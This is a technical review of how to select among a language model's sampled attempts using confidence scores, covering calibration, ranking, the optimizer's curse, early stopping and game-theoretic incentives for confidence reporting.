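On LiveCodeBench, Kang and colleagues found that choosing the program with the highest self-certainty was more accurate than greedy decoding, a single run that always takes the most likely token, and that the advantage grew with the number of attempts. This held for Llama-3.1-8B and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model built for programming. Asking the model to read its own attempts and name the most consistent one was less accurate than greedy decoding with Llama and more accurate with Qwen. It was less accurate than self-certainty with both models. Greedy decoding is a different baseline from a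 random pick, and either can be more accurate. With Llama, greedy decoding was more accurate than the first sampled answer on GSM8K and less accurate on MATH.

Selecting by confidence has shown weak results on code compared with picking at random. In Kong and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results for four models, it scored 7.1 points higher than a random pick for the distilled DeepSeek model and between 1 and 2 points lower for the other three.

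Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, tested a wider range of confidence scores on two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and KodCode, with 16 attempts per problem. At each token they computed the average, median and variance of the top ten log-probabilities, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and the entropy. They also tried combining the average score over all tokens, the last 2,048 tokens, the least confident stretch, and the least confident tenth of stretches. Every version did about as well as picking at random, and none was reliably better than the others.

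Selecting by confidence often fell far short of always picking a right attempt when there was one. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at least one of the 16 attempts was right on 73.4% of the HumanEval problems, but the best confidence rule picked a right one on only 31.7%.

Model size doesn't seem to explain why these results differ from Kang and colleagues'. Llama-8B and the distilled DeepSeek model are both small, but OLMo-2-7B is about the same size and gained almost nothing from selecting by confidence. The task or the models' training may matter more, but these experiments change too many things at once to tell.

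### Stated confidence

Probabilities that the model writes out have a practical advantage over self-certainty because they can be added up. In a confidence-weighted vote, each attempt adds its stated probability to its answer's total. If three attempts give 12 with 50% confidence each and one gives 15 with 90%, 12 wins by 1.5 to 0.9, even though the most confident attempt gave 15.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its chance of being right, then compared rules for choosing among its attempts. They averaged accuracy over seven sets of questions, including trivia, maths, science and common sense, most of them unlike the training questions. Accuracy rose with the number of attempts under every rule. A vote weighted by the model's stated confidence was the most accurate. It beat keeping the most confident attempt, taking a plain majority vote, and two rules that used average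 log-probability instead, one to pick the top attempt and one to weight the votes.

So stated confidence was useful, but more so as a weight than as the only criterion. In the earlier trivia experiment, too, a majority vote slightly beat the most confident attempt. A selector that keeps one attempt doesn't use the others, including any agreement between them.

In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) tested both rules on three sets of maths problems, with up to 16 attempts per problem. They used Qwen2.5-7B models that they had trained in two ways to state calibrated confidence. A single attempt was right almost 90% of the time on the easiest set, GSM8K, and about 9% of the time on the hardest, three years of problems from the American competition AIME. More attempts again improved accuracy under every rule,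 and coverage stayed well above the accuracy of all of them. The two ways of training gave nearly the same results. Pavlenko and colleagues do not argue that either rule is better.

A third version of the model had the lowest calibration error on MATH-500, 0.020 compared with 0.032 for the paper's preferred version, but did worse in the confidence-weighted vote because its individual attempts were less accurate (72.7% compared with 75.1%). The paper concludes that once confidence is reasonably well calibrated, the quality of the attempts matters more and confidence serves mainly as a tie-breaker.

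### Long agent tasks

An agent that searches the web or edits a large program may take many steps per attempt, so making 64 attempts takes a lot of compute. Confidence can then help decide whether to make another attempt.

In *BrowseConf* (2025), a web agent tries a question again if it isn't confident enough in its answer. With GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on two benchmarks, this took between 2.06 and 5.72 runs per question on average. The accuracy was similar to or better than that of a majority vote over ten runs, and of the confidence-weighted vote that Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed.

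If the agent's confidence carried no information, stopping after two to six runs would probably be less accurate than voting over ten, assuming that voting helps at all. So the result is good evidence that the confidence was useful. It is weaker evidence about selecting among independent attempts, because some of the later runs were not independent. In the variant that was often the most accurate, the agent had instructions to avoid answers it had already given and rejected, and ruling out wrong answers helps even if the confidence in the final answer is uninformative.

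The stopping rule compares each report with a fixed threshold, so the absolute level of confidence matters, unlike in best-of-n. An agent that always reports 95% stops after one run.

Kong and colleagues tested selection during an agent's work instead of at the end. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they let an agent work normally until it was about to make a large edit, sampled 32 versions of that step, and kept one using late-minus-early confidence. The share of bugs fixed rose from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 65.3% to 67.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose run took 18 hours instead of 8. They did not report the same test with ordinary average confidence, which shouldn't be credited with these gains given its results on LiveCodeBench.

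### Selectors trained on labelled attempts

If selecting by confidence works poorly, the model may have no usable information about which attempts are right, or token probabilities may be a bad way to extract that information. Training a small selector on the model's internal activations helps to distinguish between these explanations.

Shyamal and colleagues used a network of a few million parameters, far smaller than the models that wrote the responses, to estimate the chance that a response is right. Its only input is the activations of the model's second-to-last layer at the last token of the response. They trained it on attempts that tests or answer keys had marked as right or wrong, typically for a few hundred problems. They then tested it on a different set of problems of the same kind. For example, they trained it on HumanEval and tested it on KodCode.

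Averaging their results over four models and two sets of code problems, and over three models and two sets of maths problems, gives:

| Selector, 16 attempts | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Best confidence rule | 66.1% | 74.4% |
| Reward model (1.5 billion parameters) | 66.5% | 73.8% |
| Small trained selector | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Small trained selector, weighted vote | – | 78.9% |
| Coverage | 86.6% | 85.1% |

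The comparison favors confidence because the first row uses whichever of several confidence rules did best in each case. The trained selector still won all eight comparisons on code, by 0.4 to 6.1 points, so the activations contain information that the confidence scores don't. But this information adds little, since the trained selector recovers only three of the 20 points between the best confidence rule and coverage on code.

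It was less reliable on maths. It was 9.1 points better than confidence for Qwen3-30B on AIME problems, but more than 3 points worse for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-1.7B. A vote weighted by its scores did better than its top pick in every maths case, the same pattern Damani and colleagues found with stated confidence.

Another approach is to evaluate all the attempts together. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a small network that takes in the activations at the final answers of all n attempts and estimates the chance that each attempt is right. Unlike an attempt's own confidence, these estimates can reflect whether several attempts reached the same answer and any differences between attempts that appear in the activations.

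They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. With 64 attempts at problems from AMC12, another American competition, its choice was right 58.7% of the time. The best of the other selectors, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, got 55.2%, and the selectors they compared it with averaged 51.3%. To find out whether the advantage came from seeing all the attempts, they trained the same network to judge one attempt at a time. That version did no better than a much simpler network that looked at only the last token. The advantage became clear only with about 16 or more attempts.

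Plain majority voting came last on every set of problems in this study, but it beat self-certainty in all of Kang and colleagues' tests. These findings are compatible because self-certainty is an untrained confidence score, while the selectors in this study were trained on thousands of marked attempts. Weighting the votes by the trained selectors' scores sometimes made the results worse. In one example, only one of 16 attempts had the right answer. The simple trained network ranked it first, but it lost the weighted vote because no other attempt agreed with it.

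The weighted vote also depended heavily on recognizing equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2. Kim and colleagues tested this by using coin flips in place of the program that checks for equivalence. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the accuracy of the simple network with a weighted vote fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, roughly that of a random pick. The network that takes all the attempts as input, retrained with the coin flips, fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

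All of these selectors need marked attempts for training. They also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide. They show how much better selection could be on questions nobody can check, provided similar questions with known answers exist.

### How much of the gap confidence closes

Kang and colleagues report coverage only as curves, but their table gives an upper limit on how much of the gap between the first answer and coverage self-certainty closes. On MATH, the best rank-weighted vote reached 64.1%, and coverage must be at least that high. The gap is therefore at least 15.0 points, and self-certainty's gain of 7.6 points is at most 51% of it. The same calculation gives at most 76% for GSM8K, 48% for LiveBench-Math and 35% for CRUXEval. The true shares are lower, probably by a lot, because the curves show coverage far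 above the other results.

Those good results come from a 2024 model on questions with short answers, most of them maths. The share is negative for the newer models on HMMT and zero or slightly negative on GPQA-Diamond. On code it is close to zero in most tests, with the distilled DeepSeek model as the clear exception. Selection by token probabilities therefore works best on questions where a majority vote is available and works better, and it does little for programs, where a majority vote is not available.

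There is evidence that keeping the attempt with the highest stated confidence beats running the model once, but most of it comes from models trained to report their chance of being right. With these models too, Damani and colleagues found that a weighted vote did better than keeping the most confident attempt. All the models in these experiments are open, and most have fewer than 100 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest closed models.

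## Why calibrated reports can rank badly and the winner is overconfident

The selector uses only the order of a model's confidence reports on one question, so perfectly calibrated reports can be useless for selection, and reports can be ideal for it even when they are badly calibrated.

### Order within a question

Taubenfeld and colleagues give an example of calibrated reports that are useless for choosing among attempts at the same question. A model is right on 95% of its attempts at easy questions and 5% of its attempts at hard ones. It always reports 95% confidence on the easy questions and 5% on the hard ones. These reports are perfectly calibrated, and they also score very well on the usual test of ranking, which compares answers to different questions. If half the questions are easy, a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one about 90% of the time, and nearly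 all the other pairs are ties. But every attempt at the same question gets the same confidence, so the selector can only pick at random.

Miscalibrated reports can still rank attempts well. Suppose that in the earlier example of four attempts, each with a 30% or 90% chance of being right, the reported confidence is the square root of the true chance. Weak attempts then have a reported confidence of 55%, which is 25 points too high, and strong ones 95%. A strong attempt is still selected whenever there is one, so selected accuracy stays at 71%.

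To measure within-question ranking, Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 30 responses per question from nine open models on four sets of maths and reasoning questions. They then pooled the pairs with one right and one wrong response. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong responses yields 225 such pairs, one with 29 right and one wrong yields 29, and one with 30 right yields none. The measure therefore gives most weight to questions where the model's responses are split most evenly between right and wrong.

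| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Right response ranked higher | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no rating | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column shows how many fewer runs a confidence-weighted vote over ten attempts needs than a plain majority vote of the same accuracy. It follows the ranking column exactly. The best-calibrated measure, the yes/no rating, is the worst at ranking and saves the fewest runs. (The published formula gives no credit for ties, but a yes/no rating must tie very often, so its 52.2% is hard to explain unless ties counted as half.)

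Even 62.3% is not much better than a coin flip. With two attempts, each right with probability p, and a selector that prefers the right one in a share w of mixed pairs, the gain over a random pick is

2p(1 − p)(w − ½).

When p is one half, P(True) gains about 6 points and the 0–100 rating about 3.

With more than two attempts, the share of correctly ordered pairs doesn't determine how often the selected answer is right, because the selector keeps only the most confident attempt. Suppose ten attempts, ranked from most to least confident, are one wrong, then five right, then four wrong. Of the 25 pairs with one right and one wrong attempt, the right one ranks higher in 20, or 80%, but the selector still keeps a wrong answer.

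Some evidence suggests that differences in confidence reflect real differences in quality. For one model and one set of problems, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the ranking became steadily more accurate as the gap between two P(True) scores widened. They also had two doctoral students look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses without seeing the scores. The students found such signs in 67% of the responses with the lowest confidence for their question and 33% of those with the highest. Low confidence was associated with skipped calculations and answers that weren't among the options, but not with wavering between options.

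### Recalibration and the choice of winner

Developers can correct overconfident reports by using questions with known answers. They fit a rule that turns each reported number into a more accurate one, such as 95% into 80%. If a higher report always gives a higher corrected number, the attempts stay in the same order and the same one wins. Shen (2026) proves the equivalent result for cutoffs in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. If a cutoff can pick out a set of answers before such a correction, another cutoff can pick out the same set afterwards.

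Shen's experiments show that calibrated reports can still rank answers poorly. On grade-school science questions, Gemma3-1B, a very small Google model, was right 25.5% of the time, about as often as guessing. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the reports, cut its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030. But the reports put right answers above wrong ones in about 52% of pairs both before and after the correction. In effect, the correction replaced very high numbers with numbers near 25%, which are accurate but don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

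Some corrections make selection worse. Isotonic regression fits a step function, so all reports on the same step get the same corrected number. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. A selector may then have to choose at random between attempts it could previously tell apart.

Recalibration can change the winner when the attempts come from different models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on three sets of questions. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100, it was right 79% of the time, and when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reported 95, it was right 85% of the time. If the two disagree on a question while giving these reports, choosing the higher raw report selects Gemini's answer, but replacing each report with its measured accuracy selects GPT-5.2's. Each model's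 correction preserves the order of its own reports, but the corrections differ between models, so they can reverse the order of reports from different models. These accuracies are averages over many questions, and a correction fitted to similar questions would be a better guide to any particular one.

A correction can also change the result of a confidence-weighted vote within one model. In the earlier example, three attempts at 50% outvoted one at 90%. If a correction turns 50% into 20% and 90% into 80%, the single attempt wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned how steeply an attempt's weight rises with its confidence, which increased the share of runs saved with P(True) from 32% to 46%.

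### Ties near the top of the scale

Overstating every confidence report by the same amount preserves their order unless two or more reach the top of the scale. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in the same answers presented as its own and as a user's. For Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths, P(True) was 36 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. If every report rose by that much on a scale that ends at 100, honest reports of 70 and 90 would both become 100, and a selector couldn't tell them apart.

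Stated confidence bunches near the top. In Dai and Wang's data, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini reported 100 for 68.4% of its answers. If repeated attempts follow the same pattern, an average of about 5.5 in every eight will report 100, and the selector must pick among them at random.

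A value that common may also be weak evidence of correctness. Gemini was right 79% of the time when it reported 100 and 78% of the time overall. Dai and Wang report that, in pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Gemini gave the right one higher confidence 0.79 of the time. Given the other figures, that share could be about 0.6 at most, even counting ties as half, because roughly two thirds of the wrong answers also got 100. The reported calibration error of 0.15 is consistent with the 79% accuracy, so the 0.79 share is probably the mistaken figure.

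A finer scale doesn't help. Every model did slightly better with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100, and when Dai and Wang limited the scale to 60–100, the reports still clustered near the top. Model size doesn't seem to help either. Across Shen's eleven models, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level, not because they expressed more doubt.

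The probabilities a model assigns to possible digits can break ties between its confidence reports. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. The researchers then replaced the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by probability. For example, if the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the score is 10 × 8.8 + 3.5 = 91.5.

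This gave at least 630 distinct values on each of four sets of texts. But the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher rose only from 66.1% to 67.0%, so most of the new distinctions carried little information. The test also compared answers to different questions, so it doesn't show that the method separates attempts at the same question any better.

### How selection makes an accurate report inaccurate

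Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and attempts can report only "high" or "low" confidence. On easy questions, 80% of attempts report "high", and 95% of those are right. On hard questions, 20% report "high", and 50% of those are right.

For a single attempt, a "high" comes from an easy question four times out of five, so it is right with probability

(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.86.

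An attempt that writes "86%" instead of "high" is therefore perfectly calibrated. Now run eight attempts and keep one that reports "high", if there is one. On an easy question at least one attempt almost certainly does. On a hard question the chance is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A winning "high" is right with probability

(1.00 × 0.95 + 0.83 × 0.5) / (1.00 + 0.83) ≈ 0.75.

| Attempts | Winning "high" reports that come from hard questions | Winning "high" reports that are right |
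|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 86% |
| 2 | 27% | 83% |
| 4 | 37% | 78% |
| 8 | 45% | 75% |
| 16 | 49% | 73% |

The 86% no longer holds for the attempts that the selector keeps, because extra attempts give hard questions more chances to produce a "high", while easy questions would usually have produced one anyway. Each attempt is as accurate as before, and its report hasn't changed. Keeping a "high" may still be the best choice on every question, if the "low" attempts at that question are right less often.

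The earlier example with strong and weak attempts doesn't have this problem. A strong attempt there is right 90% of the time whatever the other three report, so a winning report of 90% is accurate. Here, the other reports contain information about how hard the question is that the winner's report doesn't include.

The selector can recover that information by counting how many attempts report "high". Every "high" is a report of 86% confidence, but how often it is right depends on the count. If exactly four of eight attempts report "high", the question is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a "high" is right 72.5% of the time. With five or more, it is right at least 92% of the time. With three or fewer, it is right at most 53% of the time, and a lone "high" is right half the time.

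### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know a closely related effect from choosing between projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. The proof is short enough to give in full, following Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value, let a be the option with the highest estimate, and let b be the one that is truly best. Then

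Vₐ − μₐ ≥ Vₐ − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the second because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. The estimates are unbiased, so the last difference averages zero, and the first difference, which is the disappointment, must therefore average zero or more.

If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the winning estimate is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The average overestimate is smaller when one option is clearly better. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected from their earlier figure of 0.22.

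*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choosing among candidate changes to a language-model system. When the candidates' measured scores have standard deviation σ, and a share h² of a measured advantage is real on average, the winner's score is too high by

(1 − h²) σ κ,

where κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, about 1.4 for eight candidates. If half of each advantage is real, the best of eight looks about 0.7 standard deviations better than it is. The formula assumes scores on an open scale, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens to percentages that pile up at 95 and 100.

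Calibration and unbiasedness are different conditions, so the "high" and "low" example is related to the optimizer's curse but is not a direct case of it. An estimate is unbiased if repeated measurements of the same true value average to that value, whereas a report is calibrated if it matches the average truth across all the answers that receive it. Smith and Winkler's remedy works for both. It replaces each estimate with the value to expect given all the estimates and what is already known about such options. Counting the "high" reports does this for the eight attempts. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities are supposed to come from. For language models, they can come from questions with known answers, provided these resemble the questions whose answers are unknown.

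Smith and Winkler also point out that the disappointment is smaller when errors rise and fall together. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, and the chooser will then pick an overestimated option. If both estimates always err in the same direction, picking the higher one adds no bias. Attempts by one model often share errors, which limits the bias from selection but also means that selection can't remove those errors.

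### When the popular answer is wrong

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat had participants answer two-choice questions alone and rate their confidence. He then paired the participants and took the more confident person's answer to each question. The members of a pair never met, so the procedure closely resembles best-of-n selection with two attempts.

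He first rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread, since some people are more confident than others about everything. This kind of recalibration across different answerers can change who wins.

In the first study, 38 people looked for the odd item in a visual display. Within each pair of people, the more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of the pair. Choosing the most confident answer from three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

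Koriat then used pairs of lines and shapes, including many for which most people pick the wrong one as longer or larger. The results for both tasks combined were:

| Whose answer | Most people are right | Most people are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better member overall | 82.5% | 26.6% |

On the misleading items, the more confident answers were worse than those of the weaker member of each pair (25.2%), and the less confident answers were the best (31.9%). General-knowledge questions showed the same pattern. For example, when two people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

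Koriat proposes that people draw a sample of clues from memory or from what they see, choose the answer that most of the clues favour, and feel more confident the more the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on similar clues, so confidence rises with an answer's popularity. The popular answer is correct only when the shared clues favour the correct answer.

His last study is the closest to running one model repeatedly, because the same people did the task twice, a week apart. On items that most people get right, the more confident of a person's two answers was right 82.5% of the time, compared with an average of 81.2% across the two sessions. On misleading items the figures were 24.1% and 25.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking by confidence helped less and hurt less than it did between different people, because one person's two answers were much more alike than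 two people's answers.

In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) had pairs discuss each item before giving a joint answer. Discussion improved accuracy on ordinary items but lowered it on misleading ones, and it made people more confident in their shared mistakes. Koriat acknowledges contrary evidence from reasoning problems, where one person can show another that an answer is wrong and a good argument can outweigh confidence. A selector that uses only confidence scores can't make this kind of correction because it has no arguments to evaluate.

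The less confident answer is better on misleading questions, so recognising those questions in advance would help. Ralph Hertwig, commenting in The Psychologist, asked whether any cues make that possible. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) studied people's repeated judgments and concluded that averaging them is safer than choosing the most confident one when you don't know which kind of question you face.

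Language models also repeat their mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from Anthropic's Sonnet. Three further runs all supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that agreement between runs predicts correctness in all twelve combinations of model and task tested, but only weakly. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

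Phalod's results fit the same pattern. P(True) gave Qwen-7B a large gain on science questions but a gain of only 7 points on TruthfulQA's misconception questions. For a distilled DeepSeek model, P(True) lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs on the misconception questions from 61% to 49%. The two question sets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

When a model's attempts share a misconception, selecting by confidence can do worse than picking at random. Suppose 80% of the attempts at a question give the same wrong answer, and half of those report "high" confidence. The other 20% are right, and a quarter of those report "high". A random pick is right 20% of the time, but a pick from the "high" reports is right only 11% of the time (0.05/0.45). With eight attempts, at least one will almost always report "high". The model can still be well calibrated overall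 if such questions are rare.

### Abstaining on the winner's confidence

The winner's stated confidence matters if the user wants to reject answers below a certain level, but not if they have to accept one. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, so that using an answer gains points on average only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. In the "high" and "low" example, accepting every "high" from a single attempt gains an average of 0.30 points, while accepting every winning "high" from eight attempts loses an average of 0.27. A cutoff chosen by testing single attempts can therefore lose points on average when used with best-of-n.

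The simplest fix is to set the confidence cutoff using the accuracy of winning attempts. This requires running the whole procedure on questions with known answers, with the same number of attempts as in actual use, and recording how often winners at each confidence level are right. The cutoff needs rechecking if the number of attempts changes.

When answers tie on confidence, a cutoff must keep or reject them all together. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' film-review test, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left 97.9% accuracy among the rest. No slightly stricter cutoff was available, so reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%. With finer scores based on digit probabilities, reaching 98% meant rejecting 28.1%. Finer scores seem more useful for setting cutoffs than for ranking.

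Shen shows that an error rate is hard to guarantee. His method uses 200 questions with known answers to look for a cutoff above which, with 95% confidence, the error rate stays below a chosen limit. It found one for only three of 22 combinations of model and task when the limit was 20%, and for none when it was 10%. The guarantee also requires that later answers come from the same process as the test answers, so for best-of-n the test answers must also be the selected winners.

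### Stopping early

Sampling until an attempt is confident enough has the same selection effect. If the system stops at the first "high", with a maximum of eight attempts, that "high" is right 75% of the time, the same as when it makes all eight attempts and keeps one. But a first "high" is less reliable the later it comes. It is right 86% of the time on the first attempt, 72.5% on the second, 59% on the third and 53% on the fourth. A fixed confidence threshold, like the one described earlier for the web agent, accepts a "high" regardless of how many attempts it took.

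A method from July 2026 uses agreement as well. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, have a model rate each answer from 1 to 10, divide the ratings by ten and add them up for each distinct answer. If the highest total is c₁ and the second highest is c₂, they compute

∫₀^½ x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx / ∫₀¹ x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx,

and stop when the result passes a threshold. Otherwise they run the model again, up to a maximum. The result is close to 1 when the leading answer is far ahead. If all attempts agree, so that c₂ is zero, it simplifies to 1 − 2^−(c₁ + 1). One answer rated 9 gives 0.73 and four matching answers rated 9 give 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, sampling would stop after four agreeing attempts rated 9, but only after twelve rated 3.

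Yang and colleagues tested the rule on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to give better-calibrated confidence ratings. The rule needed an average of 10.9 attempts to match the accuracy of a 64-attempt majority vote on questions like those in training, and 5.2 on other text questions. An older rule that only counts matching answers needed 13.7 and 12.9. They set the thresholds to match the vote's accuracy on these same questions, so the savings may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Without the calibration training, using confidence improved little on counting, and even with it they found no considerable advantage below eight attempts.

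A single overconfident attempt has less effect on this rule, because no one report can add much to the total. The rule also seems to use extra attempts where they help. On questions where it stopped within four attempts, continuing to 64 and taking a majority vote changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On the other questions, doing so raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5%. But an answer that stays the same over 64 attempts may still be wrong, and four attempts that repeat a misconception with ratings of 9 end the sampling as quickly as four correct attempts with the same ratings.

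## When honest reporting pays an attempt

Whether an attempt gains by overstating its confidence depends on how it is scored. Game theory can model this by treating each attempt as a player that knows its chance of being right, p, chooses a report, q, and receives a payoff. In reinforcement learning, a score plays a similar role to the payoff. A program scores the model's outputs on questions with known answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of output more common.

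The payoffs in the next five subsections come from calculation, not from experiments with real models. They use the four-attempt example again, in which each attempt is strong with probability 1/4 and otherwise weak. A strong attempt has a 90% chance of being right, and a weak one has a 30% chance. The selector keeps the attempt with the highest report, breaking ties at random, and the attempt it keeps wins.

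### Shared credit

Suppose every attempt earns 1 point if the kept answer is right, no matter which attempt produced it. Take a weak attempt whose three rivals report honestly. At least one of them is strong about 58% of the time. If the weak attempt reports 30%, the selector keeps a strong rival whenever there is one, and the weak attempt earns

0.578 × 0.9 + 0.422 × 0.3 ≈ 0.65

on average. If it reports 100%, it always wins and earns only 0.30. Even a report of 90%, which merely ties with the strong rivals, lowers its payoff to 0.49. Overstating changes the result only by displacing a rival with a higher report, and an honest rival with a higher report is more likely to be right. A strong attempt has no reason to be modest either, because reporting 30% would cut its payoff from 0.90 to 0.71.

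Shared credit also discourages universal overclaiming. If the other three attempts always report 100%, a weak attempt earns 0.45 by reporting less, compared with 0.41 by also reporting 100%. A strong attempt still earns more by reporting 100% (0.56, compared with 0.45).

But shared credit depends only on the order of the reports. Weak attempts that report 55% and strong ones that report 95% get the same reward as honest ones, so the scheme gives them no reason to be calibrated.

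### Private credit

Suppose an attempt earns 1 point only if it wins and is right. A weak attempt that reports 30% against honest rivals wins only when all three are weak and the tie-break favors it, which happens about 11% of the time, so it earns 0.03 on average. If it reports 100% instead, it always wins and earns 0.30. Strong attempts also gain by reporting 100%, from 0.62 to 0.90, because they then beat other strong attempts. Every attempt therefore ends up reporting 100%, and any that reports less is certain to lose. The selector is back to picking at random, and accuracy falls from 71% to 45%.

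*Multi-period competitive cheap talk with very biased experts* (Schmidbauer, 2016) models the same problem in companies. Division managers tell a chief executive how good their projects are, and each manager benefits only if the executive adopts his own project. If there is only one round, the reports carry no information.

Future rounds can encourage honest reporting, because a manager who admits that this year's project is poor may have a better one next year. In Schmidbauer's example with a single manager, project values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and projects lose 20% of their worth with each round of delay. The manager then recommends only projects worth more than 0.5, and the average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Competition weakens this effect, because a rival's project may win before the next round. Even at best, the reports have only two levels, because every manager with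 a project above the threshold wants it to look as good as possible.

A system that runs the model again when no attempt is confident has a similar structure. It gives an attempt an incentive to report low confidence only if that attempt receives some of the credit for later runs.

Partly shared interests can also make reports informative. Li, Rantakari and Yang (2016), in *Competitive cheap talk*, study two senders who care somewhat about the overall result but favour their own projects. When both report at once, a report in any equilibrium reveals only the range in which a project's value lies.

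Suppose the four-attempt example combines both kinds of credit, so that each attempt earns 1 point if the kept answer is right, plus b points if it produced that answer. Reports must be whole percentages. If b is below about 0.9, a stable outcome is for strong attempts to report 100% and weak ones 99%. The private credit rewards attempts for reporting higher than others of equal strength, while the shared credit discourages weak attempts from tying with strong ones. The kept answer is still right 71% of the time, but a weak attempt that reports 99% is right 30% of the time.

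### A penalty for winning and being wrong

An obvious correction to private credit is to take away t points when an attempt wins and is wrong. Winning is then worth

p − t(1 − p),

which is positive only if p exceeds t/(1 + t). This is the same cutoff as for guessing on an exam that deducts t points per wrong answer. An attempt above the cutoff does best by reporting 100%, and one below it does best by withdrawing.

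With t = 1, the cutoff is one half, so strong attempts report 100% and weak ones withdraw. The system answers correctly 62% of the time and gives no answer 32% of the time, as in the earlier case where weak attempts abstained. If weak attempts report 0% instead of withdrawing, the selector can still choose one when every attempt is weak, and accuracy returns to 71%.

That works only because the example has two kinds of attempt and the cutoff falls between them. If t is below 3/7, weak attempts also report 100%, and if it is above 9, strong ones withdraw too. If there were a third kind of attempt that is right 60% of the time, the selector couldn't tell it from a strong one with t = 1, because it learns only which side of the cutoff each attempt is on.

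### A Brier score with a bonus for winning

A proper scoring rule would reward the exact number. Suppose every attempt, kept or not, pays the Brier penalty (q − c)², where c is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the winner gets a bonus B. Against one rival whose reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a report of q wins with probability q. The expected payoff is

Bq − (q − p)² − p(1 − p),

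which is highest at q = p + B/2. With a bonus of 0.2, the best report is 10 points too high. Adding 10 points to every report preserves the order until the reports reach the ceiling, where attempts with p of 90% or more all tie at 100%.

More attempts tie at 100% if the rival also chooses its best report. An attempt that reports 100% then wins a share of those ties, which makes reporting 100% worthwhile even for attempts with a lower chance of being right. If both players' chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every attempt whose chance is above roughly 1 − 0.81B reports 100%. With B = 0.2, that is every attempt above about 84%.

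In the four-attempt example, even a small bonus leads equally strong attempts to compete by inflating their reports. A weak attempt that reports 31% instead of 30% adds only 0.0001 to its expected penalty, but its chance of winning against honest rivals rises from 11% to 42% because it now beats the other weak attempts instead of tying with them. To overtake a strong attempt, it would have to raise its report from 30% to 90%, which adds 0.36 to its expected penalty. If the bonus is smaller than 0.36, weak attempts stay below strong ones and accuracy remains 71%, though the reports are too high.

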